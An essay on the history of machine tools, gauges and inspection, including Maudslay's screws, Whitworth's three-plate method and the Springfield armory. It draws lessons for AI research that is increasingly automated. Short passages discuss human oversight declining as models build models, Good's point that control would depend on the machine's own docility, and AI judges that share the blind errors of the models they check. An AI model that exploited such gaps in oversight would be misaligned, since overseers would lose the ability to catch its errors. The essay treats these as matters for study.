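# Improvement loops without the human designer: lessons from machine tools and capital goods for automated AI research

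## What an improvement loop is and what a human checkpoint does in it

Capital goods are goods that people use to produce other goods, such as looms, furnaces and the equipment that makes computer chips. Machine tools are one kind. *The Development and Use of Machine Tools in Historical Perspective* (Carlsson, 1983) defines them as power-driven machines that cut, form or shape metal. They include lathes, which spin a workpiece against a cutting edge, and machines for boring, drilling, milling and grinding. Nearly every other machine contains metal parts made with machine tools, and so does every machine tool. This is why they are nicknamed "mother machines", a term that appears in Gear Technology's *The Tin Woodman and Mother Machines*.

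An improvement loop is a process whose output is used to make the next, better version of the process itself. Building lathes is an improvement loop because a better lathe can cut better parts for the next lathe, whereas a better loom weaves better cloth, which doesn't help build the next loom. According to Karl Marx, as quoted in *Marx's Capital Volume 1, Part 7b* (2011), industry had "to construct machines by machines" before it had a proper technical footing.

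Such loops can also run through several industries. Carlsson traces one in eighteenth-century Britain, where steam engines gave ironmasters the power to make more iron, the engines needed iron, and machine tools cut the iron into useful shapes. James Watt's steam engine would probably have failed without John Wilkinson's machine for boring cylinders. The American writer Stewart Brand reports in *Precision* that the gap between piston and cylinder shrank from as much as half an inch to a twentieth of an inch. Wilkinson had bought an engine to pump the bellows of his own foundry, and he was soon supplying cylinders for hundreds more.

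AI companies now run a loop with the same outline. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts, found that the leading companies already use their own best models to help build better ones. It also concluded that human oversight of the research would probably decline as the models took on more of it. Industry has run improvement loops for over two hundred years and has taken people out of them at several points, so its record is the nearest thing to evidence about what those people did in the loops.

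### How a lathe makes a lathe

In *self replicating machines*, an online discussion among people in the trade, teenut writes that machinists have built lathes with lathes many times. The builder uses the existing lathe to machine a flat surface on a casting for the headstock, the block that will hold the spinning spindle. The bed, along which the tool travels, can be a plain round bar. Once the headstock and bed are together, the new lathe can bore the hole for its own spindle.

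A person still chooses the design, sets up each cut and measures the result. Closure, the share of a loop's steps that run without people, is therefore low in this workshop. A Gear Technology article recounts an instructor's claim that you can make a Bridgeport (a make of milling machine) on a Bridgeport, but adds that this was never literally true.

The new lathe also inherits faults. A screw-cutting lathe has a lead screw, a long threaded rod that moves the cutting tool along the work at a steady rate. If the thread on that rod is uneven, the thread on the work will be uneven too. Battison (1966), in *Screw-Thread Cutting by the Master-Screw Method since 1480*, notes that the lathe Henry Maudslay built in London around 1800 could pass on to the work only the accuracy already built into it. If the new screw then becomes the lead screw of another lathe, it carries over the old unevenness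 plus whatever the latest cut added. Drift is the error that builds up as each generation copies the last.

Charles Vander Woerd wanted screws accurate enough to rule many thousands of lines to the inch on glass. In an 1884 American patent, which Battison quotes, he attributed errors in screws to changes in temperature, the springing of the metal under load, and imperfections in the lead screw used to cut them. His remedy was a very simple machine built around a master screw. Battison notes that Vander Woerd did not say in the patent how he obtained the master screw.

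### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good described the same structure for thinking machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). According to a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he gave talks on the subject in 1962 and 1963 and finished the text in May 1964, which is why some writers date it to 1964.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Toner and colleagues end their quotation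 before that condition, but it matters because people would depend on the machine itself for instructions on how to control it.

Good did not show that machines that "could design better machines" would cause an explosion. For that, each round must yield enough improvement to sustain the next, and design, rather than manufacture, energy or testing, must set the pace. Some writers doubt for this reason that AI differs in kind from older loops. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines*, for example, argues that other bottlenecks would soon limit progress. Good's argument also leaves out measurement. Before a new machine replaces an old one, someone or something has to establish that it is better by some standard. In a machine shop, a person did this with a gauge.

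### Six jobs at the checkpoint

A checkpoint is a point in the loop where someone or something can inspect the work and change it, reject it or stop it. "Keeping a human in the loop" is a coarse phrase for what goes on there, since a person at a checkpoint may be doing any of six jobs:

- choosing the aim
- comparing the work with an outside reference
- looking at it with independent eyes
- refusing bad output
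- slowing or stopping the process
- carrying skill forward

A factory can lose one of these and keep the others. The rifle works that John Hall ran at the Harpers Ferry Armory in Virginia from 1819 makes them easier to distinguish, because Hall assigned several of them to different people.

War Department officers wanted parts that would fit any rifle of the same model, because soldiers in the War of 1812 had to write off great numbers of guns that spare parts would have saved. The machinery did not require interchangeable parts. Samuel Colt later used much the same methods in a Connecticut factory that he equipped with 400 specialised machine tools, but he put mechanisation ahead of precision. Brand reports that the parts of his revolvers were not interchangeable, so an owner with a broken one had to find a gunsmith.

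An outside reference is a standard that the loop did not produce and cannot alter, and people compare the loop's output against it. Hall used 63 gauges, hardened steel templates that each part had to fit, and kept three copies of each. The makers of the parts used one set, the inspectors used another, and disagreements between them were settled with a master set. Gauges wear with use, so without the masters the standard would have drifted along with the rifles. A workshop makes its master gauges too, so they count as "outside" only to the extent that daily production neither wears nor adjusts them. For flatness, British mechanics worked out how to make a reference from scratch by scraping three plates against one another in pairs.

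Giving the inspectors their own gauges also meant that a fault in the maker's gauge would show up as a disagreement. Independence depends on who wants which answer as well as on separate instruments. In 1826 the armory's director, who disliked Hall's methods, set off a Congressional investigation of them. Three outside examiners, whose findings he did not control, spent three weeks in the works and reported that its accuracy was greatly superior to anything they had seen. In France, by contrast, the head of artillery, Jean-Jacques Gassendi, by Brand's account subverted the testing of arms to support his own position that interchangeable parts were impossible.

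A century later, inspectors at Ford's car factories used a gauge with a wide gap and a narrow one. A good rod passed through the wide gap and stuck at the narrow one, and the factories tested every part of the car this way. The gauge made it trivial to tell whether a rod was good, but somebody still needed the authority to throw a bad one away. Buyers have a version of that authority over a whole product, since they can buy from someone else.

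Machines took over some of the stopping early. Hall's machines stopped by themselves at the end of a task, so one boy could mind three or four of them. Numerically controlled machine tools follow instructions punched on a tape, and a feedback mechanism corrects or halts the cutter when it strays outside its tolerance (Duke and Brand, 1981, *Cyclical behavior of productivity in the machine tool industry*). These devices stop for conditions that a designer foresaw, but a person can also stop a process for a reason nobody wrote down beforehand. Alan Turing had this sort of stop in mind in 1951 when he imagined people keeping thinking machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). This works only if people recognise the strategic moment in time, and Toner and colleagues expect faster AI progress to leave people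 less time to notice and intervene.

Skill is the easiest of the six to overlook, because its loss takes years to show. Most of Hall's machine operators were unskilled boys of twelve to fifteen, but he employed as many mechanics to work on the machines as operators to run them. The skill had moved from making rifles to making and mending the machines that made rifles. American machine-tool firms in the 1960s and 1970s kept highly skilled workers on the payroll through slumps. Duke and Brand count this among the reasons why output per hour in the industry grew by only 1.1 percent a year between 1958 and 1980, against 2.8 percent in manufacturing as a whole. But these workers could build the next generation of machines when orders came back, and the industry was still short of skilled workers in most upswings.

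### Who left the loop and who stayed

In the historical cases, firms and governments removed the operator, the inspector or the buyer from the loop, but they never removed the designer entirely. People still decided what the next machine should be.

In Switzerland in the 1940s, automatic machines made the components of very precise boring machines in temperature-controlled rooms with nobody present, because body heat would have spoiled the accuracy. Mechanics in deep cellars then assembled the components, according to the Centre for History and Economics' *The Global History of Machine Tools*. American firms began using numerical control to build machine tools in the mid-1950s. Yet from 1958 to 1980, more than 30 percent of employees in the metal-cutting branch still worked outside production, which Duke and Brand attribute to the continued importance of engineers, designers and other leading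 staff.

The industrial cases are therefore only partial evidence. They can show what happened when a loop no longer had a worker guiding the tool by hand, or a customer who could refuse the product. Good's argument is about the designer, and we can only extrapolate from these cases to a loop in which no person sets the aim or judges the design.

### A small model of error

This report's own arithmetic model, which uses invented numbers, helps show why the kind of check matters more than the amount of checking.

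Let *e* be the error in the current generation of a machine, in thousandths of an inch, say. Building the next generation copies that error and adds some new error, *s*. A check then removes a share *d* of the total:

e(next) = (1 − d)(e + s)

If *e* starts at 5 and *s* is 1, then with no check *d* is zero, each generation adds 1, and the error reaches 15 after ten generations. With a check that removes 60 percent, the error falls to 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 in the first generation and 0.4 × 3.4 = 1.36 in the second, then settles near 0.67, where the check removes as much as each generation adds. Even this imperfect check holds the error down indefinitely, because it acts on inherited error as well as new error.

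The example also includes a blind error, which a given check cannot detect however often someone repeats it. This error grows by 0.2 per generation, a fifth of the rate of visible error.

| Generation | Visible error, no check | Visible error, 60% check | Blind error | Total with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5.00 | 0.0 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 6 | 2.40 | 0.2 | 2.60 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.6 | 1.54 |
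| 4 | 9 | 0.78 | 0.8 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 2.67 |

By the fourth generation the blind error is larger than the visible error, and by the tenth it makes up three quarters of the total. The true error falls for three generations and then rises without limit. Anyone who relies on the check sees only the visible column, where the error keeps falling.

More checking of the same kind barely helps. Running the 60 percent check twice in each generation removes 84 percent of the visible error and brings it down to about 0.19, but the blind error still reaches 2 after ten generations, as it would even if the check were flawless. A different kind of check that removes only 30 percent of the blind error in each generation does much better, because that error then levels off below 0.5.

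Hall's gauges could produce a blind error if the makers' and inspectors' sets wore at the same rate. The two sets would still agree as the parts gradually became less accurate, so measuring every part a second time would only confirm the first result. If the inspectors used the master set only when the other two disagreed, they would have no reason to use it. Ford's factories guarded against this by checking the inspection gauges against masters every day, whether or not anyone had noticed a problem.

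This crude model ignores that real checks get better and worse, that some blind errors do no harm, and that a loop may add more or less new error each time as it improves. The distinction between the two kinds of error still holds despite these complications, and it also applies to software. Toner and colleagues describe AI developers using language models at massive scale to judge AI-generated work that people would once have judged. If the judging model has the same systematic error as the model it checks, repeating the check won't catch it.

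## Flat plates and true screws in British workshops, 1797 to the 1850s

Between the late 1790s and the 1850s, British mechanics made screws and flat plates that were more accurate than the tools they made them with. They compared a piece with an outside standard, or with other pieces, to find its errors, then removed those errors by hand or built a mechanism to cancel them. Copying alone could not have achieved this, because errors accumulate from one copy to the next.

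### Maudslay's screws

Henry Maudslay left the lockmaker Joseph Bramah's workshop in 1797 and set up on his own in London. Some historians date his best-known screw-cutting lathe to that year or the next, according to the Grace's Guide article *Henry Maudslay*. The cutting tool sits on a carriage that slides along two bars. A lead screw between the bars drives the carriage, and gear wheels connect the lead screw to the spindle that turns the work. Changing the wheels changes the new screw's pitch, the distance from one thread to the next. If the lead screw has ten threads to the inch and the work turns twice for each turn of the lead screw, the new screw has twenty threads to the inch.

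The wheels do not correct unevenness in the lead screw, so Maudslay first needed a good screw to copy. Mechanics had ways of making one from scratch. Holtzapffel reports in *On Originating Screws* that Anthony Robinson, a workman at the Soho works in Birmingham, wrapped paper marked with slanting lines around a seven-foot cylinder, pricked the lines through onto the cylinder, and cut the thread with chisel and file.

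Maudslay preferred a knife. He set a curved blade at a slight slant across a turning cylinder of wood or metal, and the slanting cut carried the blade along the cylinder in a spiral. The pitch depends only on the diameter of the cylinder and the angle of the slant:

pitch = π × diameter × tan(angle)

On a one-inch cylinder, a slant of about 1.8 degrees gives ten threads to the inch. This method doesn't copy an earlier screw, so it doesn't reproduce an earlier screw's faults. But a slant just a tenth of a degree too steep makes the pitch over 5 percent too coarse. Maudslay made some hundreds of screws this way, and Holtzapffel thought it remarkable how closely many of them agreed.

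Maudslay then tried to average out the remaining faults. Holtzapffel, in *Maudslay's Methods Of Originating Screws*, describes how Maudslay turned the lead screw end for end, used different stretches of it, and sometimes coupled two lead screws with a link whose midpoint drove the tool. If one screw was three thousandths of an inch ahead at some point and the other was one thousandth behind, the tool was only one thousandth ahead. Averaging helps when the faults differ, but a fault that both screws share reaches the tool in full.

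After much of this work, Maudslay had a brass screw about seven feet long that was less than a sixteenth of an inch out against a standard measure. Gearing could hardly correct so small an error, since it would have taken a pair of wheels with 1,000 and 999 teeth, or even 2,000 and 1,999. Maudslay instead mounted the tool on the short arm of a lever. The long arm, ten times the length, followed a straight bar beside the lathe. Setting the bar one inch out of parallel over its length shifted the tool by a tenth of an inch as it travelled, so to correct an error of a sixteenth of an inch, he needed to slant the bar by only five eighths of an inch.

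A lathe with a faulty lead screw could now cut a screw of the right length. Maudslay used the standard measure to find the size of the error, and the lever subtracted it. This works only for an error that repeats on every run. *Three Dimensional Metrology* notes that software correction of modern measuring machines likewise cannot remove random errors. A straight bar also spreads its correction evenly, so it could not correct a screw that was coarse in one place and fine in another.

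Maudslay's friend Barton was working on the same problem with a different machine, which pulled the tool along with a chain or metal band. Each man made a screw 15 inches long with the same pitch. When they laid the two side by side, the threads agreed from end to end, and they considered both screws perfect. In 1810 the instrument maker Edward Troughton examined the screws through two microscopes, comparing runs of 20, 50 or 100 threads taken from different parts of each. He found errors of every kind, including variations in pitch and irregular thread angles. Using two different methods had made a shared mistake less likely, but the comparison by eye was too coarse to reveal these errors. Both men went back to work and, Holtzapffel reports, eventually succeeded.

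Maudslay also distrusted ordinary callipers, because the result depended on how the user handled them. He kept a bench micrometer beside his vice and called it the "Lord Chancellor", after England's senior judge, because he used it as the final authority in workshop disputes. It had two flat faces of hardened steel on a heavy brass bed. A fine screw moved one face until the object was just free between the two, and the scales gave the object's size to a thousandth of an inch. The instrument's accuracy depended on the screw and on the flatness of the two faces.

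### Whitworth's three plates

Joseph Whitworth went to work for Maudslay in 1825 and opened his own shop in Manchester in 1833. In 1840 he described how to make a true plane, a flat metal surface, to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Glasgow. The plate he exhibited was a cast-iron table with ribs at the back and three bearing faces to rest on, according to an 1877 book quoted in the Royal Society's *Hexagonal surface plate*. Three supports hold a plate steady on any bench, whereas a plate with four can sag under its own weight on an uneven bench and take a different shape each time someone moves it.

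Before Whitworth, Maudslay's men rubbed plates together in sets and took off the last high points with scrapers, which are hand tools with a hard edge. The Science Museum Group's *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box* describes Whitworth's use of three plates as "following Maudslay". Whitworth's own account, quoted in Grace's Guide's *Joseph Whitworth*, emphasizes a change of tool. Others planed the surfaces and then ground them together, and the results "were never true". His first step was to give up grinding. Grinding two plates together generally makes the upper one domed and the lower one hollow, as *Finishing Of Surface Plates* explains. With a scraper, the workman can take a few shavings or a little powder from one chosen spot.

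To find the high spots on a plate, a mechanic coats a second plate thinly with colour and rubs the two together. The colour transfers to the first plate's high spots. In 1840 Whitworth suggested red ochre and oil, according to CircuitousRoot, a website on workshop history. Later mechanics often used Prussian blue, so they called the process "bluing" a plate.

Halsey (1914), in *Methods of Machine Shop Work*, gives the full routine. Frederick Halsey had edited the trade journal *American Machinist* and lectured on the subject at Columbia University. Call the plates A, B and C:

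1. Plane all three as flat as the machine allows. Blue A, rub B on it and scrape the high spots on B. After several rounds, blue B and scrape A. Continue until A and B touch all over. They are now probably curved, say A hollow and B domed.
2. Put B aside. Scrape C until it fits A, without touching A. C is now domed like B.
3. Put B and C together. Two domes touch only in the middle, so the error shows. Scrape both, taking as nearly as possible the same amount off each, until they fit.
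4. Put B aside and scrape A to fit C. A and B now have the same error, so bring them together, scrape both equally, and go round again.

The algebra is short. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the heights of the middle of each plate above its edges, with a negative number for a hollow. Two plates fit when their heights cancel, so *a* = −4 and *b* = +4 (in thousandths of an inch) fit perfectly. For all three pairs to fit:

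a + b = 0, a + c = 0, b + c = 0

The first two equations make *b* equal to *c*, and the third then makes both zero. Two curved plates can match because one can be the mould of the other, but a third plate cannot be the mould of both.

How quickly the plates become flat depends on how evenly the workman divides the scraping in step 3. If *b* and *c* are both +4, he has to remove a total of 8. An even split would make both plates flat in one round. If he takes 60 percent from one and 40 percent from the other, they finish at −0.8 and +0.8, a fifth of the original error. Two more rounds at the same rate reduce the error to about 0.03. Halsey compares the process to a rapidly converging series, but adds that the work is slow and tedious.

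Linda Hall Library's *Joseph Whitworth* (2020) credits Maudslay with surfaces accurate to a thousandth of an inch and Whitworth with surfaces a hundred times flatter. It gives no measurements to support the comparison, but by either figure the mechanics' finished plates were far flatter than a planing machine could cut.

### The saddle

That algebra treats the shape of a plate as a single number, but a real surface can curve up along one diagonal and down along the other, like a saddle. The simplest example is z = xy, where *z* is the height of the surface and *x* and *y* are horizontal coordinates measured from the plate's centre. Two opposite corners are high and the other two are low.

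Putting two such plates face to face means turning one over, like closing a book. This swaps left and right, so *x* becomes −*x* and *xy* becomes −*xy*. Every high corner then meets a low one, and the plates touch everywhere. If A, B and C are all the same saddle, each pair fits even though none of the plates is flat.

Ash's *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces* demonstrates this with three sheets of paper. Each sheet has two opposite corners marked H for high and the other two marked L for low, in the same positions on every sheet. When any two sheets are folded together, each H lands on an L. If one sheet is then turned by 90 degrees and the two are folded together again, H meets H. On a real pair of plates whose corners are a thousandth of an inch high or low, the quarter turn leaves contact at only two corners. If the plates stay parallel, the gap is two thousandths at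 the centre and four at the other corners, which bluing would show immediately.

The three pairings therefore cannot reveal a saddle, even with better colour and a more careful workman. Copying would also spread the error. Halsey says a shop can copy a set of three original plates indefinitely if it retests them occasionally by the same process. A saddle would pass the retest, and every copy scraped to fit it would also be a saddle.

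The saddle belongs to a larger family. Three identical plates pass all the pairings whenever swapping left and right reverses the sign of every height. Some of these shapes are easier to expose than others:

| Shape of all three plates | First test that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Dome, x² + y² | Any pairing |
| S-shaped curve, x³ | Turning one plate 180 degrees |
| Saddle, xy | Turning one plate 90 degrees |
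| Four-lobed surface, xy(x² − y²) | Turning one plate 45 degrees |

Turning a saddle through 180 degrees is useless because it leaves the shape unchanged: (−x)(−y) = *xy*. Ash looked for a more complicated saddle that a quarter turn would also leave unchanged, did not find one, and produced a rough proof that none exists. The four-lobed surface in the last row is a counterexample. Its height rises and falls four times around a circle, so a quarter turn moves each lobe exactly onto the next.

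The general result comes from optics, where people test glass flats in threes by using light to measure the gap between each pair. Ai and Wyant (1993), in *Absolute testing of flats by using even and odd functions*, split any surface into four parts according to whether the height changes sign when *x* or *y* does. A set of pairings that includes one half turn recovers three of the parts exactly, but not the fourth, which changes sign with either and includes the saddle. A 90-degree turn recovers half of the fourth part's components, a 45-degree turn recovers half of the rest, and so on indefinitely. Their method uses six measurements and stops at 45 degrees, so it misses any pattern that repeats eight times around the circle.

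In their experiments, small changes in the surroundings and in the flats during handling limited accuracy more than this gap in the mathematics did. Smooth surfaces also have little of the finer patterns, so adding the quarter turn removes most of the danger. Ash's sheets of paper show that a saddle can survive, but not how often scraping produces one.

Neither Whitworth's account of the three plates nor Halsey's routine mentions turning them. Holtzapffel, in *Instructions For Originating Straight Edges And Trial Plates Or Planometers*, calls the third plate an "arbiter" and says that it "incontestably proves" whether all three are flat. This is false, because saddle-shaped plates can also match if they are not turned. His routine does include a step that can catch the saddle, though he does not present it as a remedy. Before comparing any plates, the workman tests each one with a straight-edge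 in all directions, including obliquely. A straight-edge laid parallel to the sides of the saddle shows no curve, but one laid along a diagonal shows a hump or a hollow if the saddle is large enough to see.

### What the workman supplied

Halsey writes that a mechanic with a scraper and a pot of paint could do this work as well in the wilderness as in the best machine shop in the world. The accuracy did not depend on the machines that roughed out the plates. It came from the workman and from a geometric fact, which is that plates that make full contact in enough different positions must be flat.

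The colour appeared in spots and patches, and the workman had to decide which were real high places and when the pattern was even enough to count as agreement between the surfaces. Holtzapffel recommends a small paper screen to cut the glare from the metal and make the patches easier to read.

He also chose where to cut and how deeply. A scrape in the wrong place takes a lot of work to correct, because the workman can't put the metal back and has to bring the rest of the surface down to the new low spot. Holtzapffel warns that the plates may get worse late in the process without anyone noticing, so the work needs more care as the error shrinks. The even split in step 3 also took judgement, since Halsey's workmen kept it roughly equal by counting scrapings.

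The decision to turn a plate could not have come from reading the colour more skilfully, because a saddle-shaped plate leaves a perfect pattern. Somebody had to ask what shape other than a flat one could produce that pattern. Once they had answered that, turning the plate became a rule that any workman could follow without understanding it.

### Halsey on errors that "breed"

Halsey argues in his second chapter that all machine work inherently tends to get worse. His example begins with a dividing head, the milling machine attachment that turns a gear blank in equal steps so that the cutter can space the teeth. Its accuracy depends on a worm (a short screw), the wheel that the worm drives, and a plate of evenly spaced holes, each of which has a small error. These errors combine differently as the blank turns, and at some position the largest errors from all three parts add together. The worst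 error in the gear is then bigger than the error in any one part.

When a lathe fitted with those gears cuts a screw, the errors of the gears add to the errors of the lathe's own lead screw. The new screw can then serve as the worm in another dividing head, which is used to cut more gears, and the cycle repeats. Vander Woerd also blamed heat and the springing of metal under load, which add new errors each time. He writes that these errors may be harmless in the first generation, but "they breed" like the rabbits in Australia.

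His answer is precision workmanship, which he defines as highly accurate work whose accuracy does not depend on the accuracy of similar work done before. The three-plate method is his model case. Toolmakers use the plates to make straight-edges, then use the straight-edges as references for scraping the guiding ways of new planing machines. A planer made this way does not reproduce the errors of the planer that cut its parts, and its work is only one step from the precision standard.

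In the earlier error model, each generation adds *s* to the error it inherits. Scraping the ways replaces that inherited error with the error of the scraping, *p*, so a firm that scrapes once every *k* generations keeps the error below *p* + *ks*, however long the line of machines becomes. Halsey concedes that some makers produced satisfactory planers without scraping each one, but insists that they had started from scraped ways and had to go back to scraping from time to time.

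Halsey supports this with reasoning and workshop experience, not with measurements of successive machines in a real line. His argument is convincing where makers copy without checking. It is weaker as a law about every generation, because errors sometimes cancel and Maudslay made better screws from worse ones by averaging and correction. But Maudslay's seven-foot screw also needed a standard measure from outside the process. Halsey adds that precision work is small in volume and out of sight, so a visitor could walk through a great factory that depended on it without seeing any.

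### Whitworth's authority

By the middle of the century, Whitworth was selling lathes and planers with massive hollow frames and very good workmanship. Halsey thought Whitworth had influenced machine-shop practice more than anyone else. From about 1850 Whitworth also sold precision gauges, and for some thirty years he was their only supplier.

Halsey also argues that Whitworth, after being a powerful force for progress, became almost as powerful a force for stagnation. In his account, British engineers could make almost anything they needed with Whitworth's standard tools, and the development of new ones practically stopped until the first years of the twentieth century. Ambitious young men who had trained with Whitworth opened their own shops and copied his designs, and the highest praise for a machine was that it was as good as Whitworth's. In America, a new shop usually offered something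 different, and its founder had often started it to do so.

He notes that people usually blamed the stagnation on trade unions, which opposed more productive machines. He accepts that this was "a contributory cause" but puts more of the blame on Whitworth's reputation. He offers no count of new designs, firms or disputes to compare the two explanations. His first chapter also contains a third explanation, that American labour was expensive and the home market was large and uniform, so labour-saving machines paid for themselves more easily there. After touring American industry in 1853, Whitworth likewise called the shortage of workers one of the chief causes of the American eagerness for machinery, in a passage that Grace's Guide quotes. Britain and America differed in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of Whitworth's reputation.

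Whitworth believed, wrongly in Halsey's view, that gauges which touch the work at both ends were fundamentally more accurate than engraved scales. He neglected scales, and American makers developed them instead. In 1851 Whitworth exhibited a measuring machine that could show a difference of a millionth of an inch, but a machine can detect a tiny difference between two objects and still give the wrong size for both. John Richards imported a Whitworth machine in 1877 to set the sizes of his own gauges. He tested it instead of trusting Whitworth's name, found it too inaccurate to use, and built another.

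A mechanic could prove that a plate was flat, and so as good as Whitworth's, by checking it against two others. Matching Whitworth's lathe, however, did not show whether some other design would do the job better. Customers might have settled that by buying other designs, but Halsey thought it was unsafe for a new firm in Britain to offer them.

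## American machine-tool builders, their customers and their inspectors, 1840 to 1910

While many British engineers were copying Whitworth's lathes, American toolmakers were selling to one new industry after another, and each brought new problems. In *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, Nathan Rosenberg (1963) explained why solutions spread so easily between these industries. Rifles, sewing machines and bicycles have different uses, but making any of them requires turning, drilling, milling and grinding metal to accurate sizes. He called this "technological convergence". A toolmaker who had solved a problem for a rifle factory could sell the same machine to a sewing-machine factory, and with enough such customers could make a living from machine tools alone.

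Few firms could specialize in machine tools before about 1840, because heavy machinery was expensive to move and a workshop made many kinds of machine for customers nearby. Railways then widened the market. Rosenberg traces several solutions from one industry to the next. In 1878 Albert Pope made his first bicycles in a corner of a sewing-machine factory in Hartford, Connecticut. Bicycles needed hardened ball bearings, which only grinding could make accurately enough. Toolmakers developed new turret lathes, which carry several cutting tools on a revolving head, to shape bicycle hubs, and locomotive builders then used them for crankpins. When demand for bicycles fell, some bicycle makers switched to cars, and after 1900 the car industry bought 25 to 30 percent of all machine tools.

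### Brown and Sharpe

One firm's records show how the loop worked. *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States* (Thomson, 2010) reports that Joseph R. Brown of Providence, Rhode Island, tried to specialise in machine tools in the 1830s but found too few buyers. He made clocks instead, and in the late 1850s his firm, later called Brown and Sharpe, began making sewing machines for another company. During the Civil War, Frederick Howe, who ran a rifle factory in the same city, noticed that men were still making twist drills by hand and asked Brown to mechanise the job.

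A twist drill has spiral grooves that carry chips out of the hole. A milling machine feeds the work past a rotating cutter with many teeth. Brown designed one that also turned the work as it moved, so that it cut a spiral groove. Howe's employer received the first of these "universal" milling machines in 1862. The machines suited toolrooms, where factories make drills and cutters for their other machines, so they helped to make more machine tools.

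In the mid-1870s Henry Leland, who headed Brown and Sharpe's sewing-machine department, convinced Brown that a machine for grinding straight and tapered parts would sell widely. Brown designed one, and Leland made the design heavier and more rigid. Another employee, Charles Norton, developed the firm's grinding machines further before leaving to found a company that built larger ones for car factories. Leland later became president of Cadillac. Thomson traced 106 prominent Brown and Sharpe workers and found that almost 70 percent moved to other firms, taking what they had learned with them.

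In *Machine Tool Output, 1861–1910*, McDougall (1966) used the company's shipping records to identify the buyer's industry for about 62 percent of the machines. Some of the totals are below.

| Machines shipped to makers of | 1880–84 | 1885–89 | 1890–94 | 1895–99 | 1900–04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine tools | 63 | 90 | 194 | 439 | 649 |
| Sewing and shoe machines | 120 | 88 | 93 | 140 | 253 |
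| Electrical equipment | 60 | 49 | 157 | 538 | 797 |
| Calculators and cash registers | 9 | 13 | 101 | 183 | 716 |
| Bicycles | 0 | 27 | 32 | 267 | 78 |
| Cars | 0 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 268 |

The first row shows the improvement loop in its strict sense, because these machines went to firms that built more machine tools. The bicycle boom began and ended within a decade, and car makers replaced the lost orders with their own for the same kinds of machine.

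These figures support Rosenberg's account of how the loop worked but place its main effect later than he does. Brown and Sharpe took until 1875 to ship its first 1,000 machine tools. By June 1905 it had shipped 23,658, more than half of them since the start of 1899. Until 1885 it earned more from sewing machines than from machine tools. McDougall concludes that light machine tools mattered little in early US industrialisation and became important only around the end of the century. He found no records from the early Philadelphia firms that made heavy and special-order tools, so his conclusion may not hold for them. Robertson (1966), in *Changing Production of Metalworking Machinery, 1860–1920*, thinks a distinct industry existed by about 1880, when a trade journal was already printing lists of the industry's members.

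Thomson also used patents to trace where the improvements came from. Americans took out fewer than one patent a year for metalworking lathes in the decade after 1836 and more than 90 a year around 1920. Between 1900 and 1921, the four leading machine-tool states had 22 percent of the country's machinists but received 44 percent of the lathe patents. They also had 59 percent of the workers in machine-tool firms, which suggests that people learned to improve lathes by building them as well as by using them. Thomson acknowledges that this correlation can't prove it.

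His evidence also suggests a larger role for users as inventors. Of the lathe patents whose use he could trace, 42 percent went to firms that used lathes to make something else, such as screws or guns. Two of the biggest changes after 1900 came from outside the machine-tool trade. Frederick Taylor, working at Bethlehem Steel, developed steel for much faster cutting tools, and General Electric led the move to drive machine tools with electric motors.

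### The inspector and the gauges

Interchangeable parts depended on inspection as well as on better machines. *Conservative Innovators and Military Small Arms* (Malone, Raber and colleagues, 1989), a history of the federal armory at Springfield, Massachusetts, describes how inspectors worked before they had instruments for measuring small parts. In 1834 the armory owned one straight-edge and no graduated steel scales. Its drawings gave no dimensions. The standard was a model musket, and gauge makers filed each gauge by hand until it fitted the matching part. If they took off too much metal, they had to start again.

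An 1828 inspection showed how much musket parts still varied. The inspectors dismantled the locks, or firing mechanisms, of five muskets made in 1819 and 1820 and tried each part in the other four locks. Of the 20 possible swaps for each part, 10 worked for the tumbler, 3 for the hammer and none for the pan. By 1849 workers could harden the lock parts before assembly, which meant they no longer relied on filing them to fit one another. The National Park Service's *Making Guns* attributes the first fully interchangeable machine-made weapons to new machines combined with gauges developed by armory employees. Malone and colleagues are less sure who was first, because documents credit some private makers with interchangeable guns years earlier and few people have tested those claims on surviving weapons.

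An inspector checked the bore of a barrel with two plugs. The thinner "go" plug had to enter and the thicker "no-go" plug had to stay out. In a surviving set for an 1841 rifle, they differ by 0.009 inch. If the go plug didn't enter, a workman could remove more metal, but if the no-go plug entered, he couldn't put metal back. The test showed whether the bore was between the two limits, but not its exact size. Ford's two-gap gauge later checked rods in the same way.

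Most armory gauges left much to the inspector's judgement. Around 1840 inspectors had 66 instruments for checking a musket, but only the bore plugs, and perhaps a device for testing the mainspring, set both an upper and a lower limit. The others were mostly slots, holes, moulds and model parts, and the inspector decided how close the fit had to be. An officer quoted by Malone and colleagues said that even in the First World War an inspector "literally carried the tolerances 'under his hat'".

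The gauges needed checking too. From 1821 Springfield supplied the inspectors of privately made guns with verifying gauges, used as standards. But apart from the bore plugs, the gauges in the 1841 set appear to be unhardened, so they would have worn with use. Errors in machine tools could also cause errors in the standards. In 1861 the armory had trouble with an inaccurate lead screw in the lathe that cut its standard threads for breech plugs, which close the rear of the barrel.

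Until 1944, foremen and inspectors at Springfield decided when to check the gauges that machine operators used. They usually waited until the rate of rejected parts was high. That rate would not reveal the wear if the operators' and inspectors' gauges had worn together, and Hall's gauges had the same weakness. In a 1917 contract, the armory ordered two sets of master gauges for its standard rifle, which had to agree within a ten-thousandth of an inch.

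The Springfield Armory paid most of its workers by the piece and charged them for rejected work, so inspectors had considerable power over the pay of the men around them. But the inspectors worked in the same shops and under the foremen. Managers worried about favouritism, hidden failures and pressure to pass bad parts, though Malone and colleagues could not establish how common these were. In 1841 a board of inspection recommended that the inspector of one group of shops answer directly to the superintendent, but the armory probably ignored it. Between 1906 and 1908 the armory finally put inspectors under their own chief, in separate rooms, and forbade them contact with workers on the shop floor.

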